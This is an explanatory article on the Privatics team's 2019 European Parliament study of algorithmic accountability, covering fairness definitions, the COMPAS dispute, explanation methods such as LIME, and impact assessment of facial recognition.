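# Inria's Privatics team on algorithmic accountability and its 2019 report for the European Parliament

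## The Privatics team and its idea of accountability up to 2019

Privatics is a privacy research team at Inria, the French national institute for digital science and technology. In *Understanding algorithmic decision-making* (2019), two of its researchers, Claude Castelluccia and Daniel Le Métayer, advised the European Parliament on computer systems that decide, or help people decide, who gets a loan, a job, a medical treatment or a prison sentence. They argued that the organisations running such systems should have to justify them, and could be penalised if they did so poorly. They thought this would protect people better than access to the software or an explanation of its results. The idea grew out of older work on how people could check what a company did with their personal data after they had handed it over.

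### The team and the two authors

Privatics was created in 2013, according to its entry in the French national register of research units (RNSR), *PRIVATICS Modèles, architectures et outils pour la protection de la vie privée*. Inria runs the team with INSA Lyon, an engineering school, and the team has ties to Inria's centres in Lyon and Grenoble. Privatics coordinated CAPPRIS, a long-term project across several Inria teams. Inria described the project as covering new threats to privacy, formal ways of measuring privacy, methods for building protection into systems from the start, and the legal and social side of the subject.

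The register entry, last updated in December 2024, lists the unit as closed, but the team was still active in 2026. In January, CNIL (2026), the French data protection authority, named several Privatics researchers as jury members for a privacy prize, and in August Inria (2026) advertised a doctoral post in the team. Boutet, a member based near Lyon, had three papers accepted in January 2026, on privacy in language models, medical research with pseudonymised records, and a tool for studying online targeting.

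Castelluccia, a research director at Inria Grenoble who works on internet privacy and security, led Privatics from July 2014 to October 2019 and co-wrote the report for Parliament while in that role. CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) lists him as one of the regulator's 18 members, or commissioners, with artificial intelligence as his area of responsibility. The members meet weekly to give opinions on draft laws and discuss recommendations. A smaller panel, on which Castelluccia does not sit, imposes the fines. He and his co-author told Parliament that supervisory authorities needed strong powers, and he now helps to govern one, so his role is relevant wherever CNIL's positions resemble the report's.

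Le Métayer had worked for years on problems involving both law and software. *Protection de la vie privée*, by Le Clainche, Le Métayer and colleagues, summarised the research of LICIT, an earlier Inria group that used formal models (mathematical descriptions of rules and systems) to connect the two fields. Le Métayer also devised a method for analysing privacy risks. *Analyse d’Impact* (2021), a French research report on connected cars, applied it to a test case alongside the methods of CNIL, the American standards institute and the German information security office.

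### Why a written policy was not enough

*Strong Accountability* (Butin, Chicote and Le Métayer, 2014) starts from the imbalance between people and the companies that hold their personal data. Once people have disclosed the data, they can only trust the company. Consent does little to correct this, since many people have no real alternative to agreeing and hardly anyone reads the terms. In one survey the chapter cites, 3 per cent of respondents claimed to read privacy notices carefully most of the time.

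People who read privacy policies carefully would not be much safer, because a policy is a declaration made on a particular day. The software may change later without its protections being updated. A subcontractor may not know about the promise, or the company may have misled its customers from the start.

The political scientist Colin Bennett had distinguished accountability for policy (what an organisation promises), for procedures (its privacy officer, staff training and internal rules) and for practice (what it does with the data). Butin and colleagues thought most legal texts did not extend to practice. They called accountability "strong" only if it covered practice, rested on precise legal commitments and involved independent auditors.

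Their worked case used PPL, a language for writing privacy rules that a computer can process. The customer and the company each state their terms, and software checks that every purpose on the company's list is also on the customer's. If the terms are compatible, the software attaches a joint agreement to the data, containing obligations that each have a trigger, an action and a deadline. For example, the company may have to delete a phone number within seven days of using it to check someone's identity. When the check happens, the system writes a log entry with the time and an identifying tag. A later entry has to record the deletion and refer to the same tag. An auditor's program then compares the log with the agreement, and if the deletion is late or missing, it reports which obligation the company broke.

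So the company had to record every operation relevant to a promise, including those of its subcontractors, and prove that the recorded sequence complied with the promise. This proof is only as reliable as the log, which the company itself keeps. Cryptography can stop an intruder from rewriting old entries, but not from deleting them or inventing new ones. Guaranteeing that the log recorded events truthfully is harder, and Butin and colleagues admitted that this depends on the design of the whole system. A company can also define its terms so loosely that almost anything counts as "marketing".

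This is partly why they wanted outsiders to do the checking. Data protection authorities lack the staff to audit a whole country, so in this scheme they would accredit and supervise private auditors. The authorities would also punish companies that failed to keep proper accounts, with the most severe penalties for forging them.

Bennett doubted that privacy law needed a new concept. Other critics feared "privacy greenwashing", where a company appoints a privacy officer, runs an awareness course and carries on as before. Butin and colleagues conceded much of this. They noted that the European Union's draft data protection law of 2012 required auditors only "if proportionate", and that the records it made compulsory would not let an auditor check the actual processing. Accountability that vague might even do harm by giving people a false sense of protection. Detailed logs also carry a risk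 because they contain personal data, so Butin and colleagues proposed logging only what the check requires. Their evidence was a design and their experience of building a log-checking system for PPL. They expected the technical costs to be marginal if engineers planned for accountability from the start, but they gave no figures.

### The study for the European Parliament

The draft became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. It strengthens people's control over the use of their data and puts more responsibility on the organisations that process it. Before any processing likely to put people at high risk, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which sets out the risks and the measures against them.

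By then work had begun on the study for Parliament, commissioned by its Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, the record kept by EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology-assessment bodies, dates the project from February 2018 to March 2019. Clément Henin, whose doctoral work on explaining algorithms both authors supervised, commented on a draft. The study is background material for Parliament's members and staff, and its opinions are the authors' own.

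Castelluccia and Le Métayer conducted a literature review covering scientific papers, reports from public agencies, ethics committees and campaign groups, and press coverage of systems in use. They drew on such varied sources because the research was so new. Much of the work on explaining algorithms had not yet reached peer-reviewed journals, and a workshop on explainable AI at one of the field's main conferences had first met in 2017. This kind of review is well suited to clarifying terms and arguments, but its claims about any particular system are only as reliable as their sources, some of which were newspaper articles.

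Their subject was the algorithmic decision system (ADS), meaning an algorithm that makes or supports decisions, together with its parameters, its context of use and any training data. The definition includes context because the same formula may be harmless for sorting a mailing list but harmful for refusing mortgages. An ADS need not use machine learning or be fully automatic. The term covers both a program that helps a doctor reach a diagnosis and one that runs a driverless metro.

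The report divides these systems into three classes by purpose. The first produces general knowledge, for instance by improving climate forecasts or discovering viruses, and affects society more than particular individuals. The second provides or improves digital services, such as route planners, credit scores and COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The third gives autonomy to physical objects such as cars, robots and weapons.

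They also distinguished three kinds of stakeholder: the designers of a system, its operators or users, and the people its results affect. These roles can overlap. Someone who follows film recommendations is both a user and an affected person, whereas a defendant given a COMPAS score is only affected.

### Showing, explaining and justifying

Safety, security and privacy are desirable in any software. Castelluccia and Le Métayer added two groups of requirements for decision systems. Intrinsic requirements concern the algorithm itself, as a function from inputs to outputs in the setting where people use it. They include fairness, which Castelluccia and Le Métayer define as the absence of undesirable bias. They treat discrimination as the form of unfairness that involves particular kinds of data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions or gender.

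Extrinsic requirements concern what people can understand of the link between inputs and outputs. The main ones are transparency and explainability. Transparency, in the narrow sense the authors chose, is access to the code, design documents, parameters and training data. This access may be public or limited to an auditor. Explainability is the availability of explanations that go beyond the system itself. An explanation can be global, covering the whole algorithm, or local, covering one result. It can describe the inner workings, the logical relation between inputs and results, or the causes of a result.

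The word "transparency" is more useful when it refers only to access, because people can have access to a system without understanding it. Many writers use it more broadly, for anything that makes a system less opaque. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, scholars whom the team cites, had pointed out that seeing inside a system does not necessarily mean understanding its behaviour, and that the ideal of transparency leaves individuals with the hard work of finding and interpreting the information.

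Castelluccia and Le Métayer use a definition of accountability that Reuben Binns published in 2017. Party A is accountable to party B for some conduct if A must justify it to B and may face a sanction if B finds the justification inadequate. This is a requirement on a process, so it can apply to any of the other properties. Depending on the question, A might answer with a proof of non-discrimination, the source code or a local explanation. Castelluccia and Le Métayer summarize transparency as showing, explainability as explaining and accountability as justifying.

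The 2014 chapter already included sanctions and the duty to give an account. Accountability now applied to how decisions are made rather than how data is handled, which makes proof harder. A log can establish whether a company deleted a phone number on time, but judging whether a score is fair requires first choosing a definition of fairness, a choice the authors regard as political.

A refused loan illustrates the differences. Lending is a current concern for regulators. CNIL's *Consultation publique sur le projet de recommandation concernant l’évaluation de la solvabilité* (2026) contains the authority's replies to comments on its draft guidance about how lenders assess creditworthiness. Suppose a bank's system starts every applicant at 500 points, adds 40 for each €1,000 of monthly income, subtracts 3 for each per cent of income already spent on debt, and subtracts 30 from anyone who has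 moved house in the past two years. The bank lends to people with 520 points or more. An applicant who earns €2,500 a month, spends a quarter of it on debt and moved last year scores 500 + 100 − 75 − 30 = 495, so the bank refuses the loan.

Under transparency, an auditor bound by confidentiality would receive the code, the design documents, the point values and the past loans from which the bank derived them. A regulator could receive the same file. The applicant might receive nothing, because restricted access still counts as transparency. If the bank published the formula, this applicant could check the sum, but only because the formula is so short. Few customers could read a model with thousands of learned parameters, and the bank could hardly hand out the training records, because they describe other borrowers.

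A local explanation would give the applicant something to act on, though the law may or may not require the bank to provide one. It would show that existing debt and the recent move lowered the score below the threshold, and that the same person would have scored 525 without the move, or 522 with debt payments down to 16 per cent of income. The auditor would want a global explanation of how much each factor counts across all applicants, since a single refusal reveals no pattern. The regulator could compare the two to check that the reasons the bank gives its customers match how the system behaves. All three might then fully understand how the system reached the refusal but still not know what justifies counting a recent move against an applicant.

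An accountable bank has to justify the rule. It would give the applicant the reasons for both the rule and the result, and somewhere to complain. It would give the auditor evidence, such as default rates for movers and non-movers with similar incomes and debts, and tests of whether the rule falls more heavily on some ethnic groups, since information about where people live can be a proxy for ethnicity. Castelluccia and Le Métayer cite figures from Missouri in which residents of postal districts with large minority populations had markedly worse insurance scores, even after allowing for income, education and unemployment. The regulator would receive the bank's justification and the auditor's findings, and could fine the bank or order it to drop the rule if the case was weak. The applicant can do neither and depends on the regulator being willing to act. Castelluccia and Le Métayer nevertheless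 ranked accountability above transparency and explainability, because it requires the bank to prove its case.

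## What the 2019 report found on fairness and explanation

Castelluccia and Le Métayer reviewed the definitions of fairness that computer scientists had proposed by 2019 and found that several conflict, so the same system can meet one definition and fail another. They also compared methods for explaining a system's results. These methods could expose some faults, but it was hard to make the explanations both accurate and easy to follow.

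### Definitions of fairness

Unfairness often starts in the training data. A system that learns from past decisions also learns the prejudices in them, and one trained on few examples from a minority makes more mistakes about its members. Overall accuracy can hide these mistakes. If a system is right about all 90 members of a majority but only 5 of the 10 members of a minority, it is still 95 per cent accurate.

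Deleting ethnic origin or religion from the data is not enough, because postcodes and other proxies remain. Most definitions therefore compare a system's results across groups. The formulas below use lending as an example. P(accepted | A) is the share of group A that the bank accepts, and ≈ means "roughly equals".

Statistical parity requires similar acceptance rates:

P(accepted | A) ≈ P(accepted | B)

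American employment regulators use an "80 per cent rule" to decide whether two groups' hiring rates are similar enough. The lower rate divided by the higher should be at least 0.80. An employer that hires 50 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants has a ratio of 0.4 and fails. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, trace the rule to Californian guidelines of 1972 and its adoption in federal guidelines to 1978.

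Statistical parity takes no account of who repays. Equalised predictive values do, by requiring that an acceptance be equally reliable in both groups:

P(repays | accepted, A) ≈ P(repays | accepted, B)

Equalised odds reverse the order. They start from how people actually behave and compare how the bank treated them:

P(accepted | repays, A) ≈ P(accepted | repays, B)

P(accepted | does not repay, A) ≈ P(accepted | does not repay, B)

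### The dispute over COMPAS

The difference between the last two definitions was central to an argument about COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded that the software was biased against black people.

ProPublica describes its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They searched criminal records for new offences within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 and above as "higher risk".

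| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The first row gives the false positive rate, which is the share of defendants who did not reoffend but were predicted to. It was 805 of 1,795 for black defendants and 349 of 1,488 for white defendants.

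Northpointe, which made COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It objected that the reporters had ignored the groups' different reoffending rates, and maintained that the scores were equally accurate for both. The table's last row partly supports this, since defendants rated higher-risk reoffended at nearly the same rate whatever their race. ProPublica replied that this was the judge's point of view. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly rated higher-risk, which was almost twice as high for black defendants.

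Both sides could be right about the numbers, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with an equation. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV be the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the system misses. In a group of N people, the system correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

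FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

An example invented for this report illustrates the conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second. The system flags 80 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, which is 40 people in the first and 16 in the second. In each group, 80 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend, so it flags 50 people in the first group, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, is therefore 20 per cent in the first group (10 of 50) but 5 per cent in the second (4 of 80).

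To bring the first group's rate down to 5 per cent while keeping its flags 80 per cent reliable, the system would have to catch only 10 of the 50 reoffenders instead of 40. A court could instead set a different threshold for each group. This can equalise the error rates, but a flag would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the system makes no mistakes, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Bargh (2026) found in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that statistical parity can also conflict with equalised odds when base rates are unequal.

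In the Broward County data, Chouldechova put the base rates at 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. These figures are less certain than the equation because they count recorded offences, and Kirat and colleagues point out that arrests are a biased measure of crime, since arrest rates differ greatly by neighbourhood and race. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found a mistake in how the reporters assembled their data, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake affected the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains after the correction.

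Castelluccia and Le Métayer overstate the incompatibility at one point by leaving out the condition about base rates, though they mention the differing rates elsewhere. They conclude that experts can define the options and explain their consequences, but that choosing an option is a matter for public policy.

The choice can be based on who suffers from each kind of mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. For a screening test that only leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter more. Kirat and colleagues add that anti-discrimination law already contains some of these choices, and that American and European law differ on them.

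Once someone has chosen a definition of fairness, engineers can try to build it in by altering the training data, adding a fairness constraint to the learning process or adjusting the finished model. Castelluccia and Le Métayer warned that this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and that many of the methods available in 2019 could handle only one sensitive attribute with two values. A later paper, *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), shows that when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything useful for prediction.

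### Three approaches to explanation

The methods in the 2019 review differ mainly in how much access they need. A black box method only requires the user to observe a system's results and, ideally, submit test cases. An outsider can use it on any kind of model, even if the operator refuses to help. A white box method analyses the code or the model itself. One such technique traces a neural network's final score back through the layers to find which parts of the input contributed most. In the constructive approach, the designer makes the system explainable from the start, so it applies only to systems that do not yet exist.

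LIME, a black box method from 2016, explains one result at a time. Suppose the bank in the earlier example replaced its points formula with a neural network, and the network rejected an applicant. LIME would create many imaginary applicants by varying the real one's income, debts and housing history, and run them through the network. It would then fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the network's decisions, giving more importance to the imaginary applicants most like the real one. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and might show that debt counted heavily against this applicant while income helped a little.

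A weighted sum may be far too simple to describe the complete network, but it can often approximate the network's behaviour near a single case, just as a small part of a curve is often nearly straight. In a medical example that the report reproduces, LIME shows that "headache" and "sneeze" pushed a system towards a diagnosis of flu, while the absence of fatigue counted against it. The method can also reveal when a system gives the right answer for the wrong reason. If a system correctly labels a picture "dog" but LIME highlights a ball, the designer knows that something needs fixing.

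Generalised additive models show how the constructive approach works. They calculate a separate contribution for each factor and add the contributions together:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(time since last move)

Each f can be a curve of any shape. For example, debt might barely affect the score up to a fifth of income and then lower it steeply. Anyone can see this by plotting the curve, which shows exactly how the model treats debt. But the factors cannot interact, so the model cannot treat the same debt differently for rich and poor applicants. An extension adds selected pairs of factors, which people can read as heat maps. Its developers tested it on predicting pneumonia risk and hospital readmission.

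Castelluccia and Le Métayer judged explanations partly by their fidelity, meaning how closely they match the system, and by their intelligibility. These criteria conflict because a perfectly faithful account of a whole neural network would be as complicated as the network, so almost nobody could follow it, and a shorter account has to leave things out. LIME partly avoids this conflict by describing only how the system treats cases similar to a given one, but its explanation may be wrong for an applicant with very different circumstances.

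An explanation can mislead people by what it omits. The review cites a study of the explanations Facebook gave users for the advertisements they saw. Facebook named only one attribute for each advertisement, and it chose the one most common among its users instead of the most informative one.

### How reliable the explanations have proved

Researchers have since tested LIME extensively, along with SHAP, which uses game theory to divide a result among the factors behind it. In an experiment in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's simple model typically accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the system's results near the case being explained, and for a fifth of the explanations it accounted for less than 50 per cent.

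*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports more mixed results. On models of Californian house prices and wine quality, both methods ranked the factors far better than chance. But both did badly on a stricter test of whether the weights they assign respond proportionally, with violation rates of 33 to 70 per cent. They seem better at showing roughly which factors matter than how much each one matters.

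Deliberate deception is a more serious problem for accountability. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites a 2020 demonstration in which researchers made LIME and SHAP produce arbitrary explanations. An operator could do the same to hide a discriminatory rule, so an auditor should not rely on these tools alone.

The methods only partly work for language models. LIME deletes words from a text to test how the model responds, which produces broken sentences unlike the model's usual input. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a second language model fill the gaps with natural wording, which helps when the model being explained sorts texts into categories. Long, free-form answers are harder to explain, and *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) describes existing methods of this kind as limited to tasks with a fixed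 form of answer.

A language model can also explain itself in words. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that people find such explanations convincing, but that it is doubtful whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. The model writes the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no special access to its own workings. People are often convinced even when the answer is wrong.

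Newer techniques look more promising. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence through a model's chain of reasoning. The method beat existing ones in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets. Those comparisons removed parts of the input and measured the effect on the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider that kind of test unreliable for language models, which may give the same answer from general knowledge without the relevant words. The result is good evidence that the method improves on older ones, but weaker evidence that its explanations are faithful.

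### Why the burden of proof should fall on the operator

Castelluccia and Le Métayer wanted transparency and explanations in most cases, and thought explanations essential for systems that advise doctors or judges. But they argued that neither could guarantee that a system was reliable, secure or fair. Even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do from its code, so access to the code mainly helps auditors and other specialists.

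Explanations are easier to use, but a right to receive them can leave the job of challenging a decision to the person with the least power. Someone refused a loan has to request the explanation, understand it, spot the mistake and persist with a complaint. A single explanation also cannot reveal a pattern of discrimination. A defendant could not have discovered the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates from one score, and ProPublica needed the records of more than 7,000 people to measure it.

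For these reasons Castelluccia and Le Métayer put the burden of proof on providers and operators. They admitted that this offers no absolute guarantee either. This approach depends on rigorous certification, regular audits, penalties large enough to matter, and authorities that can inspect the code and, if necessary, the training data.

The argument is convincing about who should do the work, but it does not specify what the operator has to prove. Northpointe offered a justification for COMPAS, and the evidence for it was fairly good by the definition of fairness the company chose. A regulator could have found that justification inadequate only if someone with authority had already decided that false positive rates mattered more.

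### The policy options

Castelluccia and Le Métayer grouped their proposals under five headings:

- developing and spreading knowledge about decision systems
- public debate about their benefits and risks
- adapting legislation to strengthen accountability, including oversight bodies
- tools and methods that support accountability
- validation and monitoring, through impact assessments and certification

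Most of the proposals concern procedure. The authors thought positions on what to allow should come from public debate rather than from experts like themselves. Kritikos (2019), in *Is algorithmic transparency and accountability necessary and/or feasible?*, presented the study to the public together with a second one that Parliament's panel had commissioned from the University of Nottingham. The Nottingham team's options overlapped with the Inria team's proposals but also included global coordination.

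Under the first heading, Castelluccia and Le Métayer asked for research that brings together computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, and for better training of engineers. They also asked that researchers have access, under strict confidentiality, to data held by private companies and public bodies, reasoning that such large collections may count as "data of public interest". They quoted a proposal to let technology companies use the data they gather for only about five years, after which a national charity would control access to it.

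Researchers can learn a lot about a system without the company's help, if the law allows it. Using AdFisher, a tool that simulates web users, researchers found that men saw advertisements for highly paid jobs more often than women with the same profile. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets lets people observe, study and test a publicly available product. But it also prohibits acquiring a trade secret in breach of a contract, so a company can forbid such tests in its terms of use. Castelluccia and Le Métayer wanted the law to state clearly that reverse engineering is lawful when it is done to analyse or explain a system or detect bias in it, whatever intellectual property the company claims.

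The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 partly met the request for data. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, or platforms' measures against those risks. The scheme opened on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect.

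Article 40 is much narrower than the two authors had in mind. It does not cover a bank's lending records, an employer's recruitment software or a court's risk scores. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. The law goes further on public data, requiring platforms to let qualifying researchers use what anyone can already see. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, the social network, €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. X's terms of service had barred researchers from collecting public data independently, the kind of contractual obstacle that the 2019 report had warned about.

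In the second group of options, Castelluccia and Le Métayer called for a public debate that includes experts from all disciplines, policymakers, professionals, campaign groups and ordinary citizens. They insisted that it should cover whether to use a system at all, not only how to improve one. They cited researchers who would stop using software to predict individual crimes and instead use data to study the causes of crime. They left much to the debate but did not explain how it would lead to a decision, which is a significant gap. They observed that decision systems can start such debates by making rules visible, as COMPAS had done for sentencing in the United States and the software that assigns students to French universities had done for admissions.

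The report proposes tools because most developers are not experts in privacy, security, fairness or explanation, and Castelluccia and Le Métayer thought written guidance would not be enough. They wanted software and methods that help developers balance accuracy and cost against these other requirements throughout a project, and tests that both developers and outside certifiers could use. They also wanted explanations to work more like a conversation, so that users could ask further questions. Language models now make such explanations much easier to build. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using them to put the output of more faithful technical methods into plain words, with a separate check on the result because the model may omit or invent causes.

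## Impact assessment and facial recognition, 2019 to 2026

Under their last heading, validation and monitoring, Castelluccia and Le Métayer recommended that every decision system undergo an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) before deployment, except those that clearly have no significant effect on people's lives, such as an electronic chess game. In 2020 they developed a method for assessing facial recognition, and in 2024 the EU included a narrower kind of assessment in the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence.

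### What an assessment should cover

An AIA would begin with legitimacy, which covers the system's purpose, technique and criteria. Assessors might agree, for instance, that preventing reoffending is a legitimate purpose for a court, but still object to a technique that finds correlations instead of causes, or to the use of a defendant's income as a criterion.

If the system passed, they would examine its qualities, including accuracy, security, privacy and fairness. The operator would have to justify its choices where two of these qualities conflict or one has several definitions. Northpointe defended its definition of fairness after journalists had tested COMPAS. Under this rule, it would have had to do so before courts used the system.

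The assessors would then consider how the system fits its human environment, meaning its users, the people it affects, outside experts and regulators. Openness would be the default. A tax authority could reasonably keep secret how it selects people for audit, since publishing the rules would make audits easier to avoid, but this would not exempt it from an independent review.

Castelluccia and Le Métayer also wanted assessors to weigh the risks of not using a system. Human judges have biases too, and some research suggested that predictions could improve their decisions. An assessment that listed only the software's dangers would leave out the harms of deciding without it.

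The two authors thought a major weakness of the GDPR's data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) was that organisations did not have to publish them or let outside researchers review them. They preferred a 2018 proposal by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, under which public agencies would invite public comments and have researchers examine a system before the agency bought it. They thought most of the proposal should also apply to sensitive private systems.

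The 2019 report encouraged certification and suggested it could be compulsory in areas such as justice and healthcare. Each sector would have its own scheme, partly because some, like medicine, already certify their equipment. The auditors would have to be independent, but cheap enough for the scheme to be workable. The report left the detailed method for algorithmic impact assessments to future ethics committees or oversight agencies.

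### Four tests for facial recognition

A year later, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2020) proposed a method of their own in *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition*. Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a template, a mathematical description of features such as the distance between the eyes, and compares it with other templates. The software can be used for authentication, which checks whether a face matches one claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone, or for identification, which searches for a face among many records. It can also track an unnamed person from one camera to the next.

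Facial recognition is unusually sensitive because people cannot easily change or hide their faces, and a camera can capture them from a distance without their knowledge. Authorities also already hold large collections of photographs. About half of American adults had pictures in databases that the FBI could search.

A project has to pass four tests in order:

- **Purpose:** is the goal legitimate, however the operator pursues it?
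- **Means:** would the chosen strategy achieve the goal, whatever technology carries it out?
- **Use of facial recognition:** is the technology justified, assuming it works perfectly and securely and has no bias?
- **Implementation:** is this particular system good enough, in the place where people will use it?

Assuming that the technology works perfectly is the most useful part of the method, because it separates objections that better engineering could remove from those that would remain. In 2019, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights had similarly observed that several of its concerns would persist even if the software never made a mistake.

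At every stage the assessors compare the proposal with alternatives, including the existing situation. They also label each argument by type. Some arguments rest on established research, such as evidence that certain algorithms are biased. Others, such as claims about how much the technology helps the police, can be tested but have not been studied enough. The rest are political, such as the view that regulation should not hold back innovation.

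These labels are harder to apply than they look. One view is that all deployment of facial recognition should be banned because a secret police would inevitably use it. The authors class this view as political, but part of it is a factual prediction that nobody can test until the harm has happened.

### The train platform

The paper illustrates the method with an imaginary railway that wants to prevent terrorist attacks on trains. The paper treats this purpose as legitimate. The railway would check at the platform entrance that each traveller's face matches a photograph linked to a valid ticket and does not appear in a police database.

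This strategy is weak even if the checks are flawless. An attacker may have a ticket and be unknown to the police, and a malicious railway employee could avoid the gate. Scanning luggage and passengers, as airports do, might prevent more attacks and would let people travel anonymously, though the queues would be longer. Under the paper's rules, the railway should now change or drop its plan. The analysis continues only to show how the remaining tests work.

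Cameras at the gates could carry out the checks effectively, so the question is whether the benefits of facial recognition justify its risks. The authors worry most that the gates would spread to buses and trams, then to cinemas and shopping centres, until nobody could go anywhere anonymously. Staff could instead scan a code on the ticket and look at the photograph themselves, but boarding would be slower and probably cost more.

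An ethical matrix, a table borrowed from bioethics, organises the findings. It has a row for each group affected, such as travellers, employees, the railway and the state, and columns for well-being, autonomy and fairness. Travellers' well-being might improve with faster boarding and suffer when the gates malfunction. Their autonomy would be reduced because they would lose the freedom to move anonymously. The matrix does not measure how likely or serious each effect is, so the participants still have to weigh the entries against one another.

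The implementation test would cover the security of the databases, the rules for adding someone to the police list, the cost, and the error rates for different groups. Error rates depend partly on a setting called the confidence threshold. With a higher threshold, police stop fewer innocent people but miss more wanted ones. Amazon recommended that police act only on matches its software rated at least 99 per cent certain, and suggested a threshold of 80 per cent for less critical uses.

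In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, against at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. This is the best-known error rate in the field, but it does not help much with the railway's decision because the software classified faces by gender and did not match them to identities.

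Tests of matching give much lower error rates. Christakis, Bannelier and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe*, cite a 2021 simulation by NIST, the American standards institute, in which several algorithms were at least 99.5 per cent accurate at recognising airline passengers. Real cameras and lighting may produce different results. Large differences between groups can persist even when errors are rare. In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

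Even small error rates affect many people at a busy station. With 100,000 travellers a day, gates that recognised 99.5 per cent of ticket holders would fail to recognise 500. If the gates also wrongly matched one traveller in 1,000 to the police list, they would stop 100 innocent people a day, even if no terrorist used the station.

### School gates and an identity app

The region around Nice and Marseille planned to try facial recognition gates at two high schools, one in each city. In October 2019 the French regulator CNIL objected that badges could control access with much less intrusion. Because CNIL objected to using facial recognition at all, more accurate cameras would not have resolved the objection.

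The administrative court in Marseille agreed in February 2020. It found that the region had not shown why badges, perhaps combined with video surveillance, would be insufficient. It also ruled that a signed form did not prove free consent, because schools have authority over their pupils. Christakis and colleagues report that the region never put the gates into operation.

The ruling on consent shows a limit of the method. The region had made participation optional, but the school still had power over the pupils. The 2020 method leaves the legal basis for using personal data to the DPIA, so a project could pass all four tests and still be unlawful.

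ALICEM was a French government phone app for proving one's identity online. To create an account, users filmed their face, and the system compared the video with their passport photo. CNIL objected that people could not freely consent to this because the app offered no other way to create an account. *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition* places the objection at the level of implementation, since the government could have answered it by adding an alternative.

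The paper raised technical objections of its own. It cited experiments in which recognition systems accepted deepfakes (computer-generated fake videos) more than 84 per cent of the time, so someone with a stolen passport might have been able to create an identity in the victim's name. The app also sent the video to a government server, although the phone could probably have made the comparison itself.

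In November 2020 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, rejected CNIL's argument. It held that people's consent was free because they had another way to connect to the service. The government later abandoned ALICEM anyway.

### Whether to ban the technology

Castelluccia and Le Métayer took no position on a ban. They wanted a general public debate first, which could lead to a total or partial ban. If it did not lead to a total ban, assessors would apply the four tests to individual projects.

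The American law professor Woodrow Hartzog thinks facial recognition should be banned entirely because he expects it to create a general sense of being watched. He calls it "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented". As *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition* summarises his view, the technology is invisible, opaque and potentially everywhere, and the photographs it needs already exist.

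Campaigners and some politicians want to stop mass surveillance in particular. *Facial recognition in European cities*, from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, objects that such systems wrongly report innocent people, discriminate against under-represented groups and discourage people from exercising their freedoms. Improving the software weakens the objection about errors but not Hartzog's, because a perfect system would be even better at watching everyone.

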